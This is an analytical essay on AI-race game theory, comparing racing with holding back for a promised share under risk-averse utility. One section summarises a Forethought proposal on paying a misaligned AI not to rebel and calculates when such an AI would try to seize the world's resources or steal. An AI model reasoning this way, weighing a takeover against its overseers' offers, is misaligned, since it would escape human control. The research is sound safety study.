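# Racing or holding back in AI when a promised share may not be honoured: how the worst cases compare

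## The case for taking a guaranteed share instead of racing

An AI race is a competition in which the first party to build sufficiently powerful artificial intelligence may gain lasting control over the others. The parties can be companies, but most writing on the subject is about the United States and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how influential the idea has become in Washington. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. President Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that would far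 exceed human ability.

First place might matter so much because AI systems can help build better AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a small lead could quickly grow into a very large one, a process called an intelligence explosion. The leader could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds to this definition that the holder must be able to sustain that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks it plausible that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents.

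It is unclear whether anyone can win a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest point out that the winner would have to push the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level, which is technically demanding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a system able to overwhelm today's rivals might not overwhelm a rival whose own AI is only slightly behind, and that states can steal models or sabotage the laboratories that train them. The argument for a guaranteed share assumes that a decisive advantage is possible, or at least that the parties believe it is.

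The loser is subordinate to the winner, which can treat it as it likes. That could mean mild dependence or something much worse. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the winner's advantage as a number from 0, where the loser gives up nothing by losing, to 1, where the winner takes all. Patell and Guest use "trampling" only for the extreme case, in which the winner threatens a country's survival.

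A party that fears this can speed up or try restraint, which means stopping or slowing its own effort, usually in return for a promised share (S) of the wealth and security that AI will create. (Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a leader's decision not to threaten the survival of the countries it has overtaken.) The rest of the case for the share is an argument about risk.

### Risk aversion in resources

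Economists use a utility function to describe how much a party values different amounts of resources. The function is concave if each further unit adds less utility than the one before, so ten extra units matter much more to a party that has ten than to one that has ten thousand. A party with concave utility is averse to risk in resources, so it turns down an even bet to win or lose the same amount because losing would lower its utility more than winning would raise it.

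The stronger that aversion, the lower a gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount a party values as much as the gamble. It equals the gamble's average payout for a party indifferent to risk and is lower, sometimes far lower, for a cautious one.

A standard family of functions captures different degrees of caution with a single number g:

u(c) = c^(1−g) / (1−g)

Here c is the amount of resources. At g = 0 the party cares only about averages, and it becomes more cautious as g rises. At g = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the logarithm of c instead, which the family approaches (up to a constant) as g nears 1. The family is called constant relative risk aversion because only proportions matter, so multiplying every amount on offer by a thousand doesn't change the party's choice. Logarithmic utility is the usual assumption in the arguments that follow. Under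 it, every doubling is worth the same, whether from 10 to 20 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

### Drexler's thousandfold argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied this to AI in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He expected AI to expand productive capacity enormously, and he asked how that would affect the motive for fighting over shares.

Suppose two parties each hold half of a total of 1. If the total grows by 50%, to 1.5, and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15, down from 0.5, so it has good reason to resist. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, a party left with only 10% holds 100, so it is far better off in absolute terms, with 200 times its original stake, even though its share has shrunk.

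Greater growth also changes the greedy party's payoffs. In base-10 logarithms, holding half of the total after a 50% expansion is a gain of 0.18 over the starting point, and holding 90% is a gain of 0.43, more than twice as much. After thousandfold growth, half is a gain of 3.00 and 90% a gain of 3.26, so nearly all the benefit comes from still being there with a decent share when the growth arrives.

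Trying to take more than that also provokes opposition, or as Drexler puts it, "greed brings risk". If a failed attempt leaves the grabber where it began, the numbers above imply roughly how often an attempt must succeed to be worthwhile. With 50% growth, trying for 90% beats accepting half if it succeeds more than about 41% of the time. With thousandfold growth, it has to succeed about 92% of the time. The required success rate is higher still if failure means a ruinous war. Drexler concluded that, allowing for risk, the gains from trying to take everything are negative.

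Under logarithmic utility, however, the step from half of the total to 90% is worth the same, 0.26, with or without thousandfold growth. It looks small after that growth only because the first step, from today's holdings to half of the new total, has become so large. In a note to a later essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler therefore insists that decision-makers must consider the whole expansion as a single choice, from where they stand today. He observes that a person on $100,000 a year cares much more about reaching $200,000 than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million, although a logarithm scores the two steps alike. If growth came in many small instalments, with a new dispute over each, it would no longer reduce the incentive to fight for a larger share.

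For a party with g above 1, the point doesn't depend on perspective. At g = 2, moving from a half share to a 90% share is worth about 667 times less in the world of thousandfold growth than in the world of 50% growth. The argument is therefore stronger for more cautious parties, and the logarithm is roughly the borderline case.

Parties also compete for things other than resources, as Drexler acknowledges. Some people want status, which is relative by nature; he thinks that great abundance softens this "to some degree", since large gaps in wealth can coexist with high living standards for all. He calls the wish for power over others "problematic" and ties it to the security worries of unequal parties. In the talk he said that people object to others' wealth and security because those tend to be used at their expense. He suggests that parties could build defences good enough to make a neighbour's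 greater resources harmless. He asserts in the essay that such defensive stability is achievable but does not demonstrate it there. This is a large omission, because a party that fears subordination worries about its security first and its consumption second. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the essay for the hope that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, also point to a forthcoming paper by Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who denies that AI can end scarcity.

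### Two powers and 10,000 units

Drexler compared a large share with a reasonable one. For a party in a race, the more useful comparison is between a reasonable share and a gamble on everything or nothing. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through this comparison with numbers. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

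In the paper's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000. Both have logarithmic utility and put their own chance of winning at 50%.

In base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. An even gamble between them has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which is the gamble's certainty equivalent. The deal offers fifty times as much, so both powers should take it. Each would even prefer a deal that gave it only 2% of the total to an even chance of getting all of it.

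The size of that margin depends heavily on g, which Forethought's example fixes at 1. A party with g = 0 values the same gamble at 5,000.5 units, so it would slightly prefer racing to accepting 5,000. At g = 0.5 the gamble is worth about 2,550 units. At g = 2 it is worth just under 2, so the party would accept a fifth of what it holds today in place of an even chance of dominating the world. The example favours the guaranteed share so strongly entirely because utility is concave and the loser's single unit is close to nothing.

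Let p be a party's chance of winning if it races. With these payoffs the certainty equivalent of racing is 10^(4p) for that party and 10^(4(1−p)) for its rival. Each must receive at least its own certainty equivalent, or it will prefer to take its chances. Whatever remains of the 10,000 units after both have received this minimum is the surplus from the deal:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

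| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's minimum (units) | Underdog's minimum (units) | Surplus (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus shrinks as the odds become lopsided because the favourite's minimum rises by far more than the underdog's falls. Every 25 percentage points added to the favourite's chance of winning multiply its minimum by ten and divide the underdog's by ten, but the underdog's starts at 100 units, so it can fall by at most 99. When the favourite is almost certain to win, it takes little risk by racing, so the deal has almost no risk left to remove. Some split that both sides prefer exists at any odds short of certainty, but both would accept an equal split only while each side's chance lies between about 8% and 92%.

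Forethought uses the same curve to argue for an early deal. Today's estimate of p already reflects everything the parties expect to learn, so on average they should expect tomorrow's estimate to be the same. But the surplus curve bends downwards on both sides of 50%, so a move in one direction loses more surplus than an equal move in the other would gain. Suppose that the odds are even now and that news next year will make one side a 90% favourite, with nobody knowing which. The surplus is 9,800 units today and will be 6,016 whichever way the news goes. A deal signed now saves the difference. A side that is already ahead may still want to hold out for better terms, but Forethought argues that the weaker side can offer it a larger cut to sign early, taken from the surplus that delay would destroy.

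### Three arrangements that go by the same name

The calculation compares a deal with a race but doesn't specify what each party does while the deal is in force. Proposals to share the gains from AI take three forms, which leave the parties in very different positions.

In a buy-out, one party abstains in return for a promised share, and the leader keeps building. This is the natural arrangement for a state that expects to lose anyway. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats sharing AI resources and technologies as a way to draw in states that are not at the forefront. The abstainer's return depends on what the leader later hands over.

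In joint restraint, both parties hold back and agree on how to divide the eventual gains from AI. Neither pulls ahead while the agreement lasts, so each keeps some means of responding to a breach. In one version that Forethought discusses, the two powers would grow in proportion and watch each other for signs of a breakaway. Two replies to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post that summarises the Forethought paper, go further. One proposes that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together, and the other would rather they agree to build none until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely. Roussel and colleagues study a mutual pause with no division of gains. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing can serve each state's own interest if it considers losing control of AI bad enough. That reason for holding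 back is separate from risk aversion in resources, which would favour a share even if everyone knew the technology was safe.

In a winner's pledge, competitors all keep racing but promise in advance that whoever wins will share. The best-known example is the Windfall Clause, under which AI firms commit in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) combines the proposal with an earlier model of an AI race and finds that such a clause encourages safer competition, that firms have no incentive to leave it midway, and that joining can benefit even a firm that dislikes donating through the clause more than it dislikes a rival's victory. However, the money goes to socially good causes, so a losing firm gains from it only as far as it cares about those causes. The losing firm does keep its own research programme, because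 it never had to stop work.

### What the argument takes for granted

Every comparison in the 10,000-unit example is between a gamble and a guaranteed 5,000 units. But the deal is worth 5,000 units only if the other side delivers them, and by then it may be able to take everything. Forethought acknowledges that a power confident of seizing most resources by defecting would have a strong self-interested reason to do so, and suggests mutual monitoring and enforcement by AI systems as a remedy. Without a reliable remedy, the deal is also a gamble, and risk aversion alone no longer determines which gamble a cautious party should prefer.

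The example also has only one bad outcome, in which a defeated racer is left with a single unit, and only racing can lead to it. Forethought remarks that parties can accept a deal with some chance of collapse, "especially if there's a fairly robust way to re-collect whatever was staked". In a buy-out, the party that holds back stakes its place in the race, which it cannot recover from a rival that has already won. The case for the sure share therefore also requires that holding back cannot end as badly as losing the race.

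## When restraint and racing can end in the same defeat

A racer loses almost everything if its rival wins. A party that holds back can also lose almost everything if the winner keeps the share it promised. It helps to compare the two choices separately on their floor, meaning the worst outcome each can lead to, and on the chance of reaching it.

In Forethought's 10,000-unit example, the racer's worst outcome is 1 unit, and a racer with a 50% chance of winning gets that half the time. The abstainer's worst outcome is 5,000 units if the promised share is certain to be delivered. If there is any chance that the winner will break the promise, the abstainer's worst outcome is whatever a winner would leave to a party it had cheated.

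Suppose that this is also 1 unit, so that a cheated abstainer and a defeated racer end up equally badly off. (They could fare differently, and that would change the result.) The choice is then between two gambles:

- Racing pays W = 10,000 units with probability p, and L = 1 unit otherwise.
- Holding back pays S = 5,000 units with probability q, and L = 1 unit otherwise.

Racing has the larger prize, but holding back may be more likely to avoid the worst outcome. Real governments would have only rough estimates of p and q, but it is easiest to start by assuming they know both.

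### How extreme caution becomes worst-case thinking

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount a party would accept in its place, and it falls as the party's risk aversion, g, rises. The table shows the certainty equivalent of racing, in units, first with an even chance of winning and then with a 99% chance.

| Risk aversion (g) | Racing with p = 0.5 | Racing with p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
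| 0 | 5,000.5 | 9,900 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 100 | 9,120 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 1.10 |

Both columns fall towards 1 unit, the racer's floor. Much better odds slow the fall without stopping it, and a short calculation explains why. Let r be the chance of ending at the floor, and take g above 1. The certainty equivalent CE is the amount for which CE^(1−g) equals the average of X^(1−g) over the outcomes X of the gamble. That average is at least r × L^(1−g), because the floor alone contributes that much. Converting back into units reverses the inequality:

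CE ≤ L × (1/r)^(1/(g−1))

As g grows, the exponent 1/(g−1) shrinks towards zero, so the factor multiplying L shrinks towards 1. The certainty equivalent also can't fall below L, because no outcome does, so it converges on L for any r above zero.

As g rises, even a tiny risk of betrayal can dominate the value of a promise. If a promise of 5,000 units has a one-in-a-million chance of betrayal, a party with g = 2 values it at about 4,975 units, but a party with g = 5 values it at only about 32.

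The same limit arose in a debate about justice. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing the rules of their society, without knowing their own place in it, would judge each arrangement by how its worst-off member fares. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, replied that this is a limiting case of maximising expected utility. He assumed that each chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and used utilities of the form −U^(−a), which have the same shape as the family above with a = g − 1. As a goes to infinity, the value of a society approaches the welfare of its worst-off member.

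The result doesn't depend on that family. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, study games between players with different attitudes to risk, using exponential utility, where a higher coefficient ρ means more caution. One of their examples is a choice between $1 for certain and a 1-in-40 chance of $40, which are both worth $1 on average. By their formula, the lottery is worth about 25 cents to a player with ρ = 0.1 and under 3 cents to one with ρ = 1. The limiting case is the "extreme pessimist", who values any gamble at the lowest payoff that has a positive probability and would refuse the lottery however large the prize. Brice and colleagues suggest that such a player is a good model for safety-critical systems, where any chance of failure is unacceptable. They add that the model is practical because someone can work out what the extreme pessimist will do without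 knowing the exact probabilities.

### The maximin rule and what is wrong with it

The extreme pessimist follows the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. The rule ignores the exact probabilities, which makes it easy to apply but is also the main objection to it.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago, which would require taking a flight that might crash. Under maximin, this person must take the bad job, no matter how unlikely a crash is or how much better the Chicago job would be. Anyone who applied the rule consistently could never cross a street. Harsanyi attributes the problem to a failure of continuity. As a danger becomes less likely, it should eventually stop determining the choice, but under maximin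 it does so until its probability is exactly zero.

The same jump occurs with the promised share. If delivery is certain, maximin favours holding back, because its worst outcome is 5,000 units, compared with 1 for racing. A one-in-a-million chance of betrayal lowers the worst outcome of holding back to 1, so maximin no longer favours either option. A party with logarithmic utility would value the slightly doubtful promise at 4,999.96 units, almost the same as a certain 5,000.

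When the worst cases are equal, maximin can't rank the two gambles. It rates a promise the winner will almost certainly keep the same as one the winner will almost certainly break, and it rates both the same as racing at any odds.

Harsanyi notes that, where a more specific principle is necessary, Rawls compares the worst-off people in two societies, then the second-worst-off if the worst-off fare equally well, and so on. This tie-break also works for gambles if each one is divided into 100 equally likely cases. With p = 0.5, racing ends at 1 unit in 50 cases and at 10,000 in the other 50. With q = 0.51, holding back ends at 1 unit in 49 cases and at 5,000 in the other 51. The 49 worst cases tie. In the 50th, the racer has 1 unit and the abstainer has 5,000, so the tie-break favours holding back. It would favour racing if q were 0.5 or less. Even an extremely cautious party must therefore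 compare p with q when the worst outcomes are equal, so it still needs probabilities.

One reason not to add maximin to a concave utility function is that doing so counts caution twice. Arrow points out that the utilities in this kind of calculation already reflect a person's aversion to risk. A government that uses logarithmic utility has already counted how much worse 1 unit is than 5,000. Harsanyi adds that maximin gives sensible advice only where it yields about as much expected utility as maximising expected utility directly. The fully guaranteed share is such a case, since logarithmic utility favours it too.

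### How much trust the promise needs

Expected utility gives an exact answer where maximin gives none. Racing has an expected utility of

p × u(W) + (1 − p) × u(L) = u(L) + p × [u(W) − u(L)]

and holding back has an expected utility of

q × u(S) + (1 − q) × u(L) = u(L) + q × [u(S) − u(L)].

The term u(L) appears in both and cancels. Holding back is better when q × [u(S) − u(L)] exceeds p × [u(W) − u(L)], or

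q/p > [u(W) − u(L)] / [u(S) − u(L)].

The right-hand side is the ratio of the two prizes, each measured as a gain in utility over the shared floor. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the ratio unchanged, so the choice of utility scale doesn't matter. Multiplying the ratio by p gives the break-even q, the chance of delivery at which the two choices are equally good. If the break-even q is above 1, even guaranteed delivery of the 5,000 units wouldn't persuade the party to hold back.

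| Utility | Ratio of prizes | Break-even q at p = 0.1 | Break-even q at p = 0.5 | Break-even q at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (g = 0) | 2.0002 | 0.200 | 1.0001 (never) | 1.800 (never) |
| g = 0.5 | 1.420 | 0.142 | 0.710 | 1.278 (never) |
| Logarithmic (g = 1) | 1.081 | 0.108 | 0.541 | 0.973 |
| g = 2 | 1.0001 | 0.10001 | 0.50005 | 0.90009 |

With even odds, a party that cares only about averages never holds back, but one with logarithmic utility does if it thinks the promise is more than 54.1% likely to be honoured. At g = 2, almost any probability above 50% is enough.

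Suppose two parties agree on all the facts, including a 0.52 probability that the winner will keep its promise. The one with logarithmic utility values the promise at 84 units and racing at 100, so it races. The other, with g = 2, values the promise at 2.08 units and racing at 2.00, so it holds back.

How reliable a promise must be depends heavily on a party's own chance of winning, as the columns for p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 show. An underdog with a 10% chance of winning and logarithmic utility should hold back even if it expects betrayal 89 times out of 100, because racing would fail 90 times out of 100. A 90% favourite should hold back only if it is more than 97% sure the promise will be kept. If both sides considered a promise 80% reliable, the underdog should therefore hold back and the favourite should race.

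The condition is easier to interpret if it gives only the proportion by which q must exceed p:

q/p − 1 > [u(W) − u(S)] / [u(S) − u(L)]

The numerator is the difference in utility between total victory and the promised share, which an abstainer gives up. The denominator is the difference between the promised share and defeat. With logarithmic utility, these differences are 0.30 and 3.70, so q must exceed p by about 8%.

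A smaller share makes the upper step larger and the lower one smaller, so the promise must be more reliable. With even odds and logarithmic utility, cutting the offer from 5,000 units to 1,000 raises the break-even q from 0.541 to 0.667. At g = 2, the same cut raises it only from 0.50005 to 0.50045. Very cautious parties care much more about whether the promise will be honoured than about the size of the share. A party with g = 2 would prefer a 60% chance of 100 units to a 55% chance of 5,000, while a party with logarithmic utility would prefer the 55% chance of 5,000.

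Unlike a smaller share, a worse defeat lowers the break-even q. Under logarithmic utility, it would be 0.556 if a loser kept 10 units, as much as it holds today, and 0.522 if a loser kept a thousandth of a unit. Making defeat worse for cheated abstainers and beaten racers alike therefore doesn't favour racing, because it enlarges the lower step and brings the decision closer to a plain comparison of p and q.

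If defeat left the loser with nothing, the utility of defeat would be the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Unless p or q were exactly 1, both gambles would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and logarithmic utility, like maximin, could not rank them.

Economic growth helps in the same way if the promise is a fixed fraction of the total. With half of 100 million units on offer instead of half of 10,000, the break-even q falls from 0.541 to 0.520. The thousandfold expansion in Drexler's argument would therefore also reduce the trust needed to hold back. But if the promise stayed at 5,000 units while the winner's prize grew to 100 million, a party with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning would race even if it were certain to receive the promised share.

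### Why more caution never favours racing

In the table, the break-even q falls as g rises but stays above p. This is true of every increasing utility function, and the proof takes only a few lines.

A utility function's curvature measures risk aversion, and "the stronger the bend the greater the risk aversion" (*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, 2023). Economists measure the bend at each level of resources c with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″/u′, which equals g/c for the family used here. If a function v has a larger coefficient than u at every level, then v = f(u), where f is increasing and concave (it bends downwards).

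Since the choice of units doesn't matter, we can set both functions to 0 at L and 1 at W. Let t = u(S), which lies between 0 and 1. The ratio of prizes under u is then 1/t.

Under the more cautious function v, the promised share is worth f(t). The curve f starts at 0, ends at 1 and bends downwards, so it lies above the straight line between its endpoints. That makes f(t) greater than t and 1/f(t) smaller than 1/t, so the more cautious party needs less trust in the promise.

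But W is larger than S, and v is increasing, so f(t) is still less than 1. The ratio stays above 1, and the break-even q stays above p. In the family with constant relative risk aversion and g above 1, the ratio is

[1 − (L/W)^(g−1)] / [1 − (L/S)^(g−1)]

Both fractions inside the brackets are less than 1, so their powers tend to 0 as g grows, and the ratio tends to 1. The break-even q approaches p but never reaches it.

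This leaves the case where the promise is no more likely to be good than a racer is to win, so that q is at most p. Here the answer is the same for everyone. Consider the chance of ending up with at least some given amount of resources:

| Amount | Chance if racing | Chance if holding back |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 unit | 1 | 1 |
| Any amount above 1 and up to 5,000 | p | q |
| Any amount above 5,000 and up to 10,000 | p | 0 |

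If q is at most p, racing gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching the largest ones. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance, and it implies that anyone who prefers more resources to less will prefer racing. The difference in expected utility shows this directly:

Racing − holding back = (p − q) × [u(S) − u(L)] + p × [u(W) − u(S)]

Neither term can be negative when p is at least q, and the second is positive if the racer has any chance of winning. The argument does not require a concave utility function, so a party would race whether it was reckless, cared only about averages or was extremely cautious.

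When racing and holding back can end in the same defeat, a party should race if the promise is less likely to be honoured than the party is to win, because racing then offers a bigger prize at better odds. If the promise is more likely to be honoured than the party is to win, caution counts in favour of holding back. A party that becomes more cautious may switch from racing to holding back, but never the other way. Concavity is therefore not the reason for racing, even though a party that fears subordination may describe racing as the cautious choice.

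### Paying an AI system not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The system could try to seize control of the world's resources, or it could cooperate in return for payment. Trying to seize control corresponds to racing, and the payment corresponds to the promised share, since the people who offered it might break their promise.

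Forethought proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that they prefer modest payments with a higher probability to world domination with a lower one. It illustrates this with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. The coefficient, 0.01, is the system's Arrow–Pratt risk aversion, and it is the same at every level of wealth. The function starts at 0 and never rises above 1, so controlling the universe has a utility of almost exactly 1.

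In the example, the AI system thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that humans are only 51% likely to pay what they promised. The worst outcome is the same either way, because a failed rebel and an unpaid cooperator both end up with $0. Rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5, and cooperation for a promised payment of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperation is better when e^(−0.01x) is below 1/51, which means x must exceed about $393.18. Forethought rounds this to $394, or about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. A risk-neutral AI that trusted people equally little would demand about 98% of the universe.

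For any p and q, with a very large prize for rebellion, the payment must exceed

(1/α) × ln[q / (q − p)]

where α is the coefficient of risk aversion. At p = 0.5 and α = 0.01, an AI that is 90% sure of payment would cooperate for $82, and one that is 60% sure would cooperate for $180. At 50.1% the price rises to about $622. At 50% or below there is no price, because rebellion dominates. Forethought states this condition in words: some deal is possible if the AI thinks that payment for cooperating is more likely than success in rebelling.

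Much weaker risk aversion would also be enough. With a coefficient of 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about everyday sums. For example, it is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. But it would refrain from rebelling in exchange for about $3.94 million, because the same utility function makes it extremely cautious when the prize is the universe.

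Forethought also warns against making AIs too cautious. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 would rather cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 than try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With a coefficient of 0.1, it would steal. An extremely cautious party cares almost only about the chance of ending up with nothing, so it chooses whatever is most likely to leave it with something, even if that is very little and means breaking a rule.

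The paper admits that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise, but argues that the preference is coherent because it satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility. Nobody could therefore exploit the AI through a series of trades that each appealed to it but together left it certain to be worse off. Harsanyi's complaint about continuity doesn't apply either, because this AI responds to probabilities. If the chance of a successful rebellion rose from 50% to 52% while trust stayed at 51%, the AI would rebel, and no offer could stop it.

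The example works because people can easily make a small promise believable. Forethought expects capable AIs to know that humans can easily afford $394, and it suggests building a long record of payments. It thinks an AI might well doubt an offer of half the universe. It also accepts that an AI powerful enough to be almost sure of winning would not take the deal.

A state in a race is in a harder position than the AI in the example. It would want a large share of the future economy, and its rival might be almost certain to win by the time that share was due. Forethought also assumes that the floors are equal, setting both at $0. A state that stopped building AI and one that kept building until it lost might have different means of protecting themselves afterwards.

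## When a broken promise leaves the abstainer worse off than a defeated racer

The result that more caution never favours racing depends on a defeated racer and a cheated abstainer ending up equally badly off, with 1 unit each in the 10,000-unit example. If one would end up with less than the other, the utility of defeat no longer cancels out of the comparison, and a cautious party has to consider how much each failure would leave it as well as how likely each one is.

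Suppose a country that raced and lost keeps 10 units, as much as it holds today, because it still has its own AI systems and the people who built them. A country that held back and never received its share keeps 1. As before, total victory brings 10,000 units, the promised share is 5,000, and a racer has an even chance of winning.

### How a higher floor changes the value of racing

Let LR be the racer's floor and LA the abstainer's. Setting the expected utilities of the two choices equal gives the break-even q:

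q = {p × [u(W) − u(LA)] + (1 − p) × [u(LR) − u(LA)]} / [u(S) − u(LA)]

The second term in the numerator is the chance that the racer loses, multiplied by how much better off a defeated racer is than a cheated abstainer. It is positive when the racer's floor is higher than the abstainer's, and zero when the floors are equal, which leaves the earlier formula.

| Risk aversion (g) | Break-even q, both floors 1 | Break-even q, racer's floor 10, abstainer's 1 | Break-even q, racer's floor 1, abstainer's 10 |
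|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0001 (never) | 1.001 (never) | 1.0001 (never) |
| 0.5 | 0.710 | 0.726 | 0.701 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.541 | 0.676 | 0.371 |
| 1.5 | 0.502 | 0.849 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.995 | 0 |

When the racer has the higher floor, the break-even q falls as caution (g) increases, reaches a minimum of about 0.655 near g = 0.83, and then rises back towards 1. More caution therefore makes the promise more attractive up to that point and less attractive beyond it.

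As a party grows more cautious, the promise first becomes more attractive to it and then less. A party that cares mostly about averages races to get 10,000 units instead of 5,000, and caution shrinks the value of that gain, which favours the promise. But caution also makes the step from 1 unit to 10 more important. In base-10 logarithms, that step is worth 1.00 and the step from 10 to 5,000 is worth 2.70. At g = 2, the values are 0.9 and about 0.1, so the party regards 10 units as nearly as good as 5,000. Racing guarantees it at least 10 units, while holding back does so only if the winner keeps its promise.

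Three parties that agree the promise is 80% reliable may still choose differently. A risk-neutral party values racing at 5,005 units and the promise at about 4,000, so it races. A party with logarithmic utility values racing at 316 units and the promise at 910, so it holds back. A more risk-averse party, with g = 2, values racing at 20 units and the promise at 5, so it races. At 80% reliability, only parties with g between about 0.34 and 1.36 hold back.

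For g of about 2 or more, a simple approximation gives the highest chance of betrayal that a party will accept:

1 − q ≈ (1 − p) × (LA/LR)^(g−1)

With these floors, each extra point of g divides the tolerable risk of betrayal by ten. It is 5% at g = 2, 0.5% at g = 3 and one in 20,000 at g = 5. The approximation no longer includes the promised share. At g = 2, raising the offer from 5,000 units to 9,999 lowers the break-even q only from 0.9501 to 0.9500. To win over a very cautious party, a rival therefore has to make the promise more reliable or betrayal less damaging, rather than offer a larger share.

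If the promise is no more likely to be kept than the racer is to win, racing is still better for everyone who prefers more resources to less. But a promise with better odds than the race is no longer enough to persuade a very cautious party to hold back. Maximin, which could not rank the two choices when the worst cases were equal, now favours racing unless delivery is certain. Its ranking is the same whether the chance of betrayal is 99% or one in a million, which is Harsanyi's objection again.

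The change affects underdogs most. With equal floors and logarithmic utility, a party with a 10% chance of winning would hold back if it thought the promise was at least about 11% likely to be honoured. With a racer's floor of 10 units, that threshold rises to 35%, and at g = 2 it rises to 91%. For an underdog that cares only about averages, it is 20%. If officials in its government agree that the chance of delivery is 30%, those indifferent to risk would advise holding back and those with logarithmic utility would advise racing. They differ only in their attitude to risk, so concavity is the reason to race in this case.

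At g = 2, even a party with no chance of winning should keep racing unless the promise is more than 90% likely to be kept, because racing leaves it in a better position when it loses. A party with logarithmic utility and a 90% chance of winning would not hold back even for a guaranteed 5,000 units.

A gap smaller than tenfold also matters, but it dominates the choice only for a more cautious party. The next table keeps the abstainer's floor at 1 unit and the chance of winning at one half.

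| Racer's floor (units) | Break-even q at g = 1 | Break-even q at g = 2 | Break-even q at g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.1 | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.581 | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.676 | 0.950 | 0.99995 |

If a defeated racer would keep only a tenth more than a cheated abstainer, a party at g = 2 should still hold back for a promise that is 55% reliable. In the limit of extreme caution, any gap between these two outcomes, however small, raises the break-even reliability q to 1. Whether the argument for racing matters in practice therefore depends on the size of the gap and on how cautious governments are.

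### When the abstainer has the higher floor

Suppose the floors are reversed, so that a defeated racer keeps 1 unit and a cheated abstainer keeps 10. With logarithmic utility, the break-even q drops to 0.371, well below the racer's 50% chance of winning. It is zero when g is about 1.26 or higher. At g = 2, for example, racing is worth about 2 units, while a party that holds back ends with 10 even if the winner breaks its promise, so it would hold back without any promise.

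Extreme caution therefore favours whichever choice has the better worst case. A racer's worst case must account for any disaster that racing could cause, as well as peaceful defeat. Suppose a defeated racer keeps 10 units, but racing also carries a 1% chance of a war that leaves the racer with 0.1 units. The chance of winning stays at 50%, the chance of ordinary defeat falls to 49%, and an abstainer faces no risk of war. With logarithmic utility, the break-even q falls only from 0.676 to 0.670. At g = 2 it falls from 0.950 to 0.851. At g = 3 it falls from 0.995 to zero, because racing is now worth slightly less than the single unit that a cheated abstainer keeps.

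A very cautious government could thus go from refusing almost any promise to accepting a worthless one after counting a 1% risk it had previously left out. Its choice depends on its estimate of a remote catastrophe, which is probably what it knows least about.

### What each party might have left

A defeated racer could keep more than a country that stopped racing years earlier, because it would have more to defend itself and bargain with. It would own models and data centres and employ people who understand the winner's technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about decisive advantages suggest that these might be enough to hold off a winner with only a small lead. The racer would also be more likely to notice early that its rival was pulling away. The winner might buy the racer's cooperation to avoid cyberattacks or to get its chips and engineers.

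The defeated racer has this advantage over the abstainer only if the winner's lead is less than total. If the winner can disable the racer's systems with little loss to itself, those systems do not improve the racer's worst case. The racer and the abstainer then both depend on how the winner chooses to treat them, and the winner may treat the racer worse.

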